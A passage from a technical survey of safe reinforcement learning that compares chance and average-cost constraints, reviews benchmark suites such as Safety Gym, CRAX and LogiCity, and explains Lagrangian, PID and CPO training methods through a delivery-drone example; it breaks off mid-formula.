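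Such small risks are hard to confirm by testing. If 1% of flights had a violation, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 flights. *CRAX* evaluates each final policy on 128 episodes. Even with a true violation rate of about 2.3%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of those episodes contained a violation. Estimating an average cost near 25 takes far fewer episodes, unless rare disasters account for most of it.

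### For k steps or for all time

A guarantee for 1,000 steps does not cover the next 1,000. If a drone has a constant, independent risk of 0.00001 of violating a constraint at each step, the probability of at least one violation is about 1% after one 1,000-step flight, 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The probability approaches 100% as flights continue, so a constant nonzero risk per step, however small, cannot support a guarantee for all time.

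Goodall and Belardinelli therefore let the tolerance shrink over time so that even an infinite sum stays within the budget. An operator could allow a risk of 0.5% on the first flight, 0.25% on the second, and half the previous flight's risk on each later one. The total never exceeds 1%, but the tenth flight is allowed a risk of only about 0.001%. The drone therefore needs somewhere to wait with practically no risk. The invariant set provides this because the disturbances are assumed to be bounded and the backup policy is assumed to withstand all of them. If an arbitrarily strong gust can strike at any time, no policy can meet the guarantee.

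*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) also limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, with no time limit and no discounting. Because the reward is discounted and the safety constraint is not, the best policy may need to remember more than the current state. The method therefore adds a "safety level" to the state, the probability of a later violation that the agent may still accept. The agent can divide this allowance unevenly between possible outcomes as long as the average does not exceed the current level. For example, a drone with 1% left and a 10% chance of meeting a gust could allow 5.5% if there is a gust and 0.5% if the air is calm, since 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. The method can be used only if the transition probabilities that affect safety are known.

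### What discounting does to a limit

A limit on discounted cost is much looser than the same limit on undiscounted cost. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) used cost discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995 on Safety Gym tasks. With γ = 0.99, an agent that violates the constraint at every one of 1,000 steps has a discounted total of only about 100. If a limit of 25 applied to that total, the agent could steadily violate the constraint at one step in four, or 250 times per episode. With γ = 0.995, it could do so about 126 times.

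Discounting gives late violations little weight. With γ = 0.99, violations at every step of the second half of a 1,000-step episode add only 0.65 to the discounted cost. Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to assuming that each step has a 1% chance of being the last, which is a poor model of a flight with a fixed length.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how discounting affects a chance constraint. They assign a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, where T+1 is the number of steps, and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this ensures that the probability of any violation is at most δ. With discounting, their bound is δ multiplied by the average of γ^(−t) over the episode. For δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 30% at γ = 0.995, and at γ = 0.99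 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A stricter limit can compensate. In practice, they still obtained better results with discounting and a smoothed cost, and their policies were safer than the bounds imply.

### Which flights and which policies the guarantee covers

"Safe with 95% probability" can refer to the training process rather than the flight. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with a stated probability over the randomness of learning, that every policy it selects keeps its expected cost within the limit. Even when this guarantee holds, a policy may violate the constraint on every flight if the limit is high enough.

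A constraint that holds on average over starting states may also fail at some of them. If the average risk over ten launch sites is 1%, the risk could be 10% at one site and zero at the other nine. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by requiring their bound to hold from every permitted starting state.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they begin. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that aim for safety once learning has converged from those that also try to guarantee it during training. The first group usually limits the total cost, and the second usually limits the cost at each step. Safety after convergence may be enough for a policy trained entirely in simulation, but a drone that learns while flying needs protection from its first flight.

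### Speed limits and no-fly zones

Average limits are practical because an expected total cost has the same mathematical form as an expected return, so an algorithm can estimate it from experience in the same way, without a model of the environment. Chance constraints are harder to optimise, and Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work relied on approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues could in principle train directly on whether each whole episode was safe, but this tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since one yes-or-no result per episode does not show which step went wrong. They used summed costs in their experiments instead.

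An average limit also lets the designer trade a stated amount of safety for performance. Stricter requirements usually reduce the reward, and avoiding every violation may be impossible in gusty wind.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept average limits for wear or resource use, but not for collisions with people. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting that researchers tune to make training work. Their algorithm aims for zero cost. If costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero, with or without discounting, so most of the distinctions above disappear. But a trained policy may only come close to zero, and then the size of the remaining average matters again.

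A constraint on the average total cost suits a speed limit meant to reduce noise or energy use, because going slightly too fast for a few steps does little harm and the drone can slow down again. The designer should choose the cost function with care. For example, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) assigns a cost of 1 to any speed above the limit, however large the excess. If the limit protects people in a particular place, a per-step bound fits better, because going slowly elsewhere does not make up for speeding past a school. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a per-step bound from a total budget by checking each action against a threshold based on the remaining budget and time.

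A no-fly zone around an airport needs a constraint that always holds or, where wind makes certainty impossible, a chance constraint that keeps the undiscounted probability of any violation during the whole flight below a very small δ. Allowing even a small probability of violation complicates shielding. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield for probabilistic safety cannot keep both strong guarantees of classical shields, which are safety and the greatest possible freedom for the agent. For example, suppose two shortcuts each carry a risk of 0.8% and the limit is 1%. Either shortcut is acceptable alone, but a shield that always permits both also permits a flight that takes both and exceeds the limit.

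The two kinds of requirement can apply to the same flight. An operator could surround the no-fly zone with a buffer, limit the average time spent in the buffer, and forbid any crossing of the inner boundary.

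## Which environments are used, and what do they forbid?

The benchmarks use two kinds of environment. In the first, a physics engine simulates a robot among hazards, and the benchmark adds up a cost over each episode. The second consists of smaller tasks, mostly on grids, where a researcher can write down every state and transition and compute the exact chance of a violation. Constrained learning needs only experience, so it can run on either kind. Most shields also need a model of the task, which few of the physics suites supply.

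### Robots and hazards in Safety Gym

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, combines three robots with three tasks. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it must coordinate to drive straight. Doggo walks on four legs. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a marked circle. In Button, it must press whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push, it must push a box into a circle.

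Five kinds of object can carry a cost:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter.
- Vases are small, fragile blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid and do not move.
- Gremlins move quickly, so the robot has to stay out of their path.
- Buttons carry a cost if the robot presses the wrong one.

Each job has three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so researchers can use it to check whether an algorithm can learn the job. Level 1 adds some unsafe objects, and Level 2 adds many more. With three robots, this gives 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints. At Level 1, each Goal layout also contains one vase and each Push layout one pillar, but hitting these objects does not violate a constraint.

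The environments report costs but set no limit on them. Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the user and use a limit of 25 in their own experiments. They also merge all the costs into one, so a step with two unsafe interactions still has a cost of only 1.

### One episode of the Goal task

Safety Gym places the robot, the goal and the hazards at random at the start of each episode. The robot has no map. Its sensors measure its speed, acceleration and rotation, and a simulated lidar gives the direction and distance of nearby objects, with separate readings for goals and hazards. By default, Safety Gym computes the lidar readings from the objects' positions, so the robot can detect a hazard behind a pillar that would block the reflected light a real lidar measures.

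The robot then picks an action, which for Point is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward and a cost. *CRAX* gives the reward for its own version of the task as

r_t = α_dist · (d_{t−1} − d_t) + α_goal · n_t,

where d_t is the distance to the goal after step t, n_t is the number of goals reached in that step, and the two α are weights. The robot earns a little for every centimetre of progress and a bonus on arrival.

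The progress terms along a route add up to the starting distance from the goal minus the final distance, because the intermediate distances cancel. A robot that starts 3 m from the goal therefore receives the same total progress reward whether it drives straight through a hazard or takes a detour, which only adds time.

Neither reaching a goal nor entering a hazard ends the episode. After each goal, a new one appears elsewhere, the hazards stay where they are, and the robot continues until step 1,000, so a robot that takes shorter routes can reach more goals. Suppose the straight line to each goal takes 40 steps, 10 of them inside hazards, and a detour around the hazards takes 50. A robot that always drives straight reaches 25 goals and spends 250 steps inside hazards, while one that always takes the detour reaches 20 goals and spends none. A limit of 25 hazard steps per episode allows an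 average of 2.5 straight runs, which raises the average total to only 20.5 goals.

The trade-off can be just as mild in practice. *CRAX* plots one episode each for two trained agents at the easiest level. The agent that ignored costs drove through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while the constrained agent drove around most of the hazards and reached 31.

The newer version of the task surrounds the arena with walls and uses more hazards than the original, with 12 at the easiest level. Its higher levels shrink the goals and add solid obstacles that block the robot's way. It also sums the costs from different hazards, so a robot standing in two at once incurs both costs.

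### A geofence in the Circle task

Safety Gym's benchmark environments contain no boundary that the robot must stay inside. Its code includes a Circle task, which rewards running in a circle, but only for debugging. Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task does have boundaries, and *CRAX* uses the same idea for its geofence.

The robot in Circle has to orbit a fixed point at a target distance. Its reward at each step is

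r_t = α · v_tan / (1 + |ρ_t − ρ*|),

where v_tan is its speed along the circle, ρ_t is its distance from the centre and ρ* is the target distance. It earns most by driving fast at exactly the right distance. At each step outside the permitted region, it incurs an indicator cost. The boundary does not physically stop the robot, and crossing it does not end the episode.

At Level 1, the fence is two parallel lines at x = −1.125 m and x = 1.125 m. Level 2 adds limits on the other axis, making the region a square that extends 1.05 m from the centre in each direction, with one hazard inside. Level 3 reduces that distance to 0.975 m and adds a second hazard.

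How much the task conflicts with the fence depends on the target distance. If that distance is 1.5 m, a robot on the ideal circle at Level 1 is outside the lines for 46% of each lap, so at a cost of 1 per step its total cost would be about 460 in 1,000 steps. At Level 2, the corners of the square fence are 1.485 m from the centre, so the entire ideal circle lies outside it. At Level 3, the largest circle that fits inside the fence has a radius of 0.975 m. A robot on that circle gets 1/(1 + 0.525), or about 66%, of the reward it would get at the same speed on the ideal circle.

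A safe robot loses only some time in the Goal task, but in Circle it has to give up the best route. At Level 3, *CRAX* shows an unconstrained agent orbiting outside the fence for the whole episode, while a constrained agent drives a tighter loop inside the fence and briefly touches one hazard.

Circle tests a simple, static fence with straight sides parallel to the axes. Without the hazards, the permitted region is convex. A real operating area may have inward corners, temporary closures or a curved edge, and staying inside a square does not show that an agent can handle any of these.

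### Eight tasks at three levels of difficulty

*CRAX*, published in June 2026, covers more than navigation. The table lists its eight tasks and the robot used for each in the experiments. Some tasks also support other robots.

| Task | Robot | Job | Constraint | Change from Level 1 to Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Reach one goal after another | Avoid hazards | 12 hazards, then 16, then 20 |
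| Circle | Point | Orbit at a target distance | Stay inside a boundary | Smaller region, up to 2 hazards |
| Push | Point | Push a block into a goal | Avoid hazards | Goal speed of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Move forward | Keep below a speed limit | Limit falls from 1.41 to 0.71 m/s |
| Height | Humanoid | Move forward | Keep the body low | Ceiling falls from 1.30 to 1.00 m |
| Lift | Six-legged spider | Walk forward | Keep certain feet off the ground | 2, 3 and 4 restricted feet |
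| Pathway | Two-legged walker | Walk along a path | Do not step in hazards | Maximum gap between hazards falls from 6 to 2 m |
| Reach | Two-link arm | Reach a target | Keep the arm out of hazards | 4, 7 and 10 hazards |

These tasks use five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries. Contact means that a restricted foot touches the floor. Speed and contact violations normally have a fixed cost per step, while the height cost grows as the robot rises above the limit.

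In Push, the robot incurs a cost for touching a hazard, but the block can pass through hazards freely. In Pathway, only the feet count toward the cost, and falling over adds a further cost. A fall ends the episode, so without that penalty an agent in trouble could fall to stop its costs from growing. In Reach, the simulator checks a set of points along the arm's two links, so it can miss contact between those points.

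The easiest level does not always restrict the agent. In Height and Pathway at Level 1, even an agent that ignores costs ends training within the cost limit of 25. In Velocity, the Level 1 speed limit equals the speed an unconstrained robot of the same type reaches, and the Level 3 limit is half that. Results on the harder levels are therefore better evidence of safety.

Height resembles the ceiling of a drone geofence, but it makes a humanoid crouch. Only Circle has a horizontal fence. Five of the eight tasks have hazards on at least one level, and no task has a deadline.

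### Other suites with simulated physics

Safety-Gymnasium combines navigation tasks like those of Safety Gym with speed limits for walking robots. The navigation and speed tasks in *CRAX* are based on it, but most of the navigation tasks are harder in *CRAX*, so scores from the two suites are not comparable. The speed task for Ant, a four-legged robot, is the closest match because both suites use the same robot and the same limit of 2.62 m/s at the easiest level.

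Bullet-Safety-Gym, from 2022, has four types of robot: a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. Two of its four tasks involve boundaries, which makes them more prominent than in Safety Gym. In its version of Circle, the robot orbits between two lines, and in Run, it travels along an avenue between two lines while keeping to a speed limit. The robot can physically cross the lines, but doing so adds to the cost.

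Safe-control-gym, also from 2022, is aimed at both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers. It simulates a pole balanced on a cart and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. Constraints limit quantities such as position, speed and motor force. Unlike the suites described above, it gives users the equations of motion in symbolic form, so a controller or a shield can calculate an action's effect. Users can also add disturbances to test whether a method that relies on the equations still satisfies the constraints.

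Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended Safety Gym to more robots and to three dimensions in *GUARD*. They describe Bullet-Safety-Gym as realistic but with too few types of robot, and safe-control-gym as limited to very simple dynamics, though they were presenting a competing suite. Their ready-made robots include arms with three and six joints and a quadrotor controlled by the force on each of its four propellers. The three-dimensional hazards are floating spheres, which resemble a drone's keep-out zones more closely than circles on a floor do.

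GUARD also has "ghosts", hazards that move slowly towards the robot. Some are solid and others can pass through the robot. Users can set the ghosts' speed and the distance at which they start to chase. Ghosts and ordinary hazards follow the same cost rule, so swapping one for the other isolates the effect of pursuit. When Zhao and colleagues made this comparison, an unconstrained agent incurred more cost with ghosts for every type of robot. They provide 72 predefined test suites, each named after its task, robot and hazards. In Goal_Point_8Ghosts, for example, the Point robot must reach a series of goals among eight ghosts. Their experiments set the target cost to zero, which is stricter than Safety Gym's target of 25.

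In GUARD's Defense task, the robot must prevent moving targets from entering a protected circle, which resembles a geofence. The targets turn away when the robot approaches them, and the robot earns reward for keeping them far from the circle. An intrusion doesn't count as a safety violation, so a robot that lets every target in can still have a cost of zero.

Human-robot gym is a suite in which a robot arm works close to a simulated person. It includes a shield that stops the arm before the person could touch it while it is moving. Scores therefore measure the learned policy and the shield together, and a policy that often chooses unsafe actions may mainly appear slow.

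### Small grids with known probabilities

The AI Safety Gridworlds are the simplest of these environments. In the island world, the shoreline acts as a keep-in fence. The grids are small enough to write out a complete model by hand.

Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in the Gymnasium library, adds randomness. The agent has to cross a frozen grid without falling into a hole. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 1/3 and to the left or right of that direction with probability 1/3 each. The usual maps have 16 or 64 cells, and the code includes the full table of transition probabilities. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole or runs out of steps.

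An agent never slides backwards, so it can avoid a neighbouring hole by heading directly away from it. On the small map, however, one cell in the second row lies between two holes, and every action there has at least a 1/3 chance of ending in a hole. An agent can avoid all risk by always heading up from the start, in the top left corner, but it will then slide back and forth along the top edge forever and never reach the goal.

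With no limit on the number of steps, the recursion for reach-avoid probabilities gives a best possible chance of 14/17, or about 82%, of reaching the goal. No training algorithm can reduce the chance of failure below the remaining 18%. No such figure is available for a physics suite, so if an agent there violates a constraint in 18% of episodes, nobody knows whether a better policy exists.

MiniGridSafe, which Pranger and Könighofer published in 2026, lets users build such grids without writing the model themselves. It extends MiniGrid, a popular library of grid tasks, with slippery tiles, actions that may repeat, and other moving actors. One command exports the grid as a model in the language of PRISM, a program that computes probabilities of this kind. Generating the environment and the model from the same description removes a common source of error in shielding, a mismatch between a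 hand-written model and the simulator.

Pranger and Könighofer use two grids. In the slippery cliff, the agent must reach a goal without sliding into lava. Tiles tilt north or south, and the agent slips in that direction with probability 0.1. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. The constraint limits the probability of entering the lava over an unbounded number of steps.

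The shield in their experiments allows a risk of 0.01 or 0.001. If one slip can carry the agent into the lava from a neighbouring tile, it takes two slips in a row from the next tile and three from the one after that, as long as the agent tries to retreat each time. Each extra tile therefore cuts the risk to roughly a tenth, and the stricter threshold keeps the agent about one tile farther away. The probability limit works like a buffer zone along the edge of the lava, whose width depends on how slippery the ground is.

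In the other grid, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The adversary patrols a fixed route in the demonstration, but users can program it to follow the agent. Either way, the adversary in the exported model can make any move and always chooses the worst one for the agent, so the guarantee holds even if the patrol route changes. However, the shield may block moves that would be safe given the actual route. The agent loses 0.01 points at each step, which discourages it from waiting too long for a completely clear path.

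The exact calculation limits the size of these tasks. The shielding software lists every state separately, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces.

### A school and a military zone in LogiCity

LogiCity simulates a city on a grid and is used mainly for research that combines learning with logical rules. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) built two navigation tasks in it for *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stop. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a safety rule or runs out of steps, so it can contain at most one violation.

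Each episode has a 50% chance of taking place during school time. If it does, pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal, and the agent may not enter their cells. Otherwise, those streets are free. The agent observes its coordinates and whether it is school time, so it has to learn a rule that depends on the situation.

The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells and also contains a military zone that the agent may never enter. The zone is a band four cells deep between the start and the goal, stretching from column 14 to the right edge of the map. If the street layout is ignored, the direct route takes 40 moves but crosses the band, and the shortest route around the band's left end takes 78. A random explorer is unlikely to find such a long detour, and it receives no reward until it does. The task tests whether a method can learn to reach the goal while always staying out of the zone.

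The Stochastic Map is smaller, with 23 × 23 cells, three pedestrians and no military zone. It is difficult because, at each step, the agent has a 0.3 probability of repeating its last move instead of making the new one. Ascari and colleagues compare this to inertia, since an agent that brakes late may keep moving.

If an agent heading straight for a pedestrian chooses to stop at every step, each failed attempt repeats its previous move and carries it one cell forward. Once an attempt succeeds, the agent is safe, because any later failure would only repeat the stop. With n empty cells between them, the agent hits the pedestrian only if its first n + 1 attempts all fail.

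| Empty cells ahead when braking starts | Chance of hitting the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.81% |

The agent has to start braking with three empty cells between it and a pedestrian to keep the risk of a collision below 1%. The safety rules from Ascari and colleagues cover only the next cell. They forbid moving into a cell with a pedestrian and always count stopping as safe, so they permit a step forward when there is one empty cell ahead. The agent is then next to the pedestrian and has a 30% chance of hitting them even if it immediately tries to stop. The rules correctly describe which cells are forbidden, but an agent that relies on them alone will brake too late.

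The observation also omits the agent's last move, which affects what happens next. An agent one cell below a pedestrian is in much more danger if it has just moved up than if it has been standing still, but its coordinates are the same in both cases. A cautious agent can compensate by keeping its distance from pedestrians or by choosing another street.

### Moving gates

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tests predictive shields, which simulate an action's result before allowing it, on 13 tasks that use continuous positions and speeds instead of grids. Five have fixed surroundings and come from earlier work: two obstacle tasks, two road tasks and the classic mountain car problem, in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. The other eight have moving obstacles.

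Those eight environments combine four layouts with two kinds of vehicle. In the simplest layout, obstacles move across the agent's path. In the second, a circular wall with a small opening rotates around the goal, so the agent must time its approach to pass through the opening. The third has two such walls, one inside the other, and the fourth has thicker walls. One vehicle can accelerate in any direction, while the other has two separately driven wheels and must turn before it can change course, which makes the same layout harder.

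A rotating gate limits how long the agent has to pass through, even though no rule sets an explicit time limit. If the opening takes 20 steps to sweep past the place where the agent enters, and the agent covers 5 cm per step, it can cross a wall up to 1 m thick. In a thicker wall, the edge of the opening would reach the agent before it got out, unless it also moved sideways with the opening. The agent therefore has to judge before entering whether it can get through. Stopping halfway may not be safe, so braking, the obvious backup policy among fixed obstacles, is less useful here.

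The tasks count any entry into an unsafe state as a violation and allow none. Because the shield has an exact model with no randomness, Banerjee and colleagues count how often it intervenes, and count violations only for the methods without a shield. They acknowledge that requiring perfect information and deterministic motion could limit real-world use. The LogiCity map with inertia would already break this assumption.

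### How the environments compare

In the table of suites, "simulator only" means a method can try actions and see the results but does not receive equations or transition probabilities.

| Environment | What the agent must avoid | How violations count | Exact model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | Hazards, fragile, fixed and moving objects, wrong buttons | Summed cost, usually 1 per unsafe step | Simulator only | 18 constrained environments, 1,000 steps |
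| Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) | Obstacles, boundary crossings, excess speed | Summed cost | Simulator only | 4 robots, 4 tasks |
| Safe-control-gym (2022) | Breaking limits on position, speed or force | Violations of stated limits | Symbolic equations | Cart with pole, 1D and 2D quadrotors |
| GUARD (2023) | Fixed hazards and pursuing ghosts, in 2D and 3D | Summed cost, target of 0 | Simulator only | 72 test suites |
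| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Hazards, boundary crossings, excess speed | Summed cost | Simulator only | Navigation tasks of 1,000 steps, speed tasks |
| CRAX (2026) | Hazards, boundary crossings, excess speed or height, forbidden contact | Summed cost, limit of 25 | Simulator only | 8 tasks, 3 levels each |
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | Water, in the island world | Distance to water must stay above 0 | Short enough to write by hand | At most 10 × 10 cells |
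| Frozen Lake | Holes | A fall ends the episode | Full table of probabilities | 16 or 64 cells |
| MiniGridSafe (2026) | Lava or capture | Probability of a violation | Automatic export | Small grids |
| LogiCity tasks (2026) | Military zone, pedestrians at school time | A violation ends the episode | Rules for neighbouring cells | 23 × 23 and 43 × 43 cells |
| Predictive-shield tasks (2024) | Unsafe states, including moving walls | No violation permitted | Exact and deterministic | 13 continuous tasks |

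Obstacles are the best-covered constraint in both families. The physics suites include solid, fragile, moving and pursuing obstacles, and the smaller tasks add cases where the right distance to keep from an obstacle can be worked out from a known probability.

Geofences get less attention. The physics suites test keep-out fences as hazards, but their keep-in fences are mostly straight lines, and the usual limit of 25 lets an agent cross them regularly. The military zone in LogiCity is closer to a real restricted area because it is always forbidden, a single entry ends the episode, and it lies directly in the agent's way.

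Step-bounded reachability can mean either a look-ahead requirement or recovery. A look-ahead requirement is easy to check on a small grid with an exact model. The tasks with gates and moving obstacles test recovery, because a predictive shield must check whether the backup policy can still reach safety in time. The physics suites measure neither directly. An agent has to anticipate violations to do well in them, but the score counts only those that occur.

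### Missing deadlines

None of the suites in the table counts a missed deadline as a safety violation in its standard tasks. Time is not among the five constraint types in *CRAX* or the five kinds of unsafe object in Safety Gym. The Goal tasks in both suites could not have a deadline for finishing, because a new goal appears each time the robot reaches one.

Some of the grids have a goal that ends the episode and a limit on the number of steps. In LogiCity the limit is 800 steps on the Large Map and 250 on the Stochastic Map. An agent that runs out of time misses the reward of 1 but breaks no safety rule, as in Frozen Lake. The per-step penalty in MiniGridSafe's adversary task gives the agent a reason to hurry, but 100 steps of penalties only cancel out the reward for reaching the goal.

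Existing tools can express deadlines. For example, PRISM's query language can limit the number of steps, as in Pranger and Könighofer's look-ahead query. The closest thing to a scored deadline is the 30-step surfacing rule that Goodall and Belardinelli added to Seaquest, but that game is not part of a standard safety suite.

To test the delivery drone's battery limit, a researcher would therefore have to modify an existing task. On LogiCity's Large Map, this would mean adding the number of remaining steps to the observation and imposing a cost of 1 if they run out before the agent reaches the goal. The step limit would determine what the task tests. The present limit of 800 is about ten times the 78 steps needed for the shortest route around the military zone, so it would rarely matter to an agent that knows the way. With a limit of 100, the agent could take at most 22 extra steps to avoid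 pedestrians. With a limit of 60, it would have to miss the deadline or enter the zone.

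## How do constrained-learning methods train an agent to respect a limit?

Constrained-learning methods learn only from the observations, rewards and costs that a simulator outputs. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimate its expected return J and expected total cost J_C, adjust the policy slightly and repeat. Neural networks called critics help by predicting the future return and cost from each state. The methods differ mainly in how the cost influences each adjustment.

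### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by charging the agent a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit d:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The method looks for the policy π with the highest L when λ ≥ 0 is set to make L as small as possible for that policy. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy keeps within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return.

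In practice, training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to increase J − λ · J_C, with λ held fixed. The second changes the multiplier using the latest measured cost and a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d)).

Suppose λ starts at 0, the latest batch has an average cost of 60 per episode, the limit is 25 and the step size is 0.01. The multiplier rises to 0 + 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, so in the next policy update each unit of cost cancels 0.35 units of reward. If the average cost then fell to 15, the multiplier would drop to 0.25. PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues tested in Safety Gym, adds these multiplier updates to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy close to the previous one.

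The earlier problem of three routes past a forbidden zone shows how large the multiplier has to be. Flying straight across returned 42 with three steps in the zone, and going all the way round returned 30 with none. The two routes are equally good when the multiplier sets a penalty of (42 − 30)/3 = 4 per step in the zone. The agent prefers the straight route when the penalty is below 4 and goes round when it is above 4.

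If flights may spend an average of at most one step in the zone, the best policy goes straight on one flight in three. But an agent that always picks the single best route for the current multiplier never learns to mix the two routes. With a step size of 0.6, it flies straight until the multiplier reaches 4.8, goes round twice while the multiplier falls to 3.6, flies straight once, and repeats this cycle forever. The policies in a cycle average exactly one step in the zone, as required, but every third policy spends three steps there, so whether the final policy keeps the limit depends on when training stops.

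### Why the cost overshoots, and how to damp it

A neural network cannot switch routes immediately, and the delay makes the swings larger. In a simple model, learning to earn reward adds 10 to the cost between updates, and the multiplier subtracts 20 times its own value. The cost cannot fall below 0. With the same starting cost of 60 and limit of 25, the standard rule gives the first two columns of results below. The last column comes from a modified rule, explained after the table.

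| Update | Cost, standard rule | Multiplier, standard rule | Cost, modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.35 | 60 |
| 2 | 58 | 1.06 | 38 |
| 4 | 31 | 1.35 | 22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.99 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.49 | 21 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 24 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.00 | 26 |
| 14 | 42 | 0.27 | 26 |
| 16 | 47 | 0.71 | 25 |

Under the standard rule, the multiplier rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too large and drives the cost to 0. The multiplier falls while the cost is below the limit, and by the time the cost reaches the limit again, the penalty is too small to keep the cost from exceeding it.

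Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard rule adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. When an integral controller is badly tuned, its correction typically lags the error by a quarter cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

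Their remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which sets the multiplier from three quantities:

- the current excess, Δ = J_C − d;
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ);
- the latest increase in cost, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).

The multiplier is then λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂), where K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed weights. Setting K_P and K_D to 0 gives the standard rule. The last column of the table uses K_P = 0.02, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0. At a cost of 60, the proportional term adds 0.70 to the standard rule's 0.35, so the multiplier immediately becomes 1.05. The proportional term falls to 0 as soon as the cost returns to the limit.

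The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost rises from 10 to 20, and the integral term is zero. With K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.05, the multiplier is −0.10 + 0.50 = 0.40, even though the cost is still below the limit. In one Safety Gym task, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. A larger K_I also suppressed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and reduced the return.

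The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right multiplier grows tenfold, and the controller's weights have to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's.

Better control of the multiplier does not help if the cost estimates are wrong. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the instability to inaccurate estimates early in training, which push both the policy and the multiplier in the wrong direction. They use an augmented Lagrangian, in which the effective multiplier is max(0, λ + ρ · excess), with ρ fixed. With λ = 0.35, ρ = 0.02 and an excess of 35, it is 1.05, the same as under the PID rule above. At the limit, the effective multiplier returns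 to λ, so in theory the added term does not change the best policy.

Neither version of the multiplier limits the cost of any single policy during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-legged robot that stayed roughly within its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

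### Checking the cost before each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to prevent such spikes by predicting the cost of a new policy before adopting it. The prediction uses advantages. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy there, and A_C(s, a) is the extra cost. From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the policy π that maximises the average of A under two conditions:

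- J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, so the predicted cost is within the limit;
- D(π, π_k) ≤ δ, so the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities is small.

The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies near the current one for which CPO relies on its predictions. CPO needs this region because its predictions use averages over states that the current policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others. The predictions have the right value and slope at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, and become less accurate further away.

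If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, CPO accepts any small change that adds at most 5 to the predicted cost. If the current cost is 60, there may be no policy in the trust region with a predicted cost as low as 25. In that case, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. Unlike the Lagrangian method, CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier can't accumulate across updates and overshoot.

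Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update that meets both conditions, the discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²,

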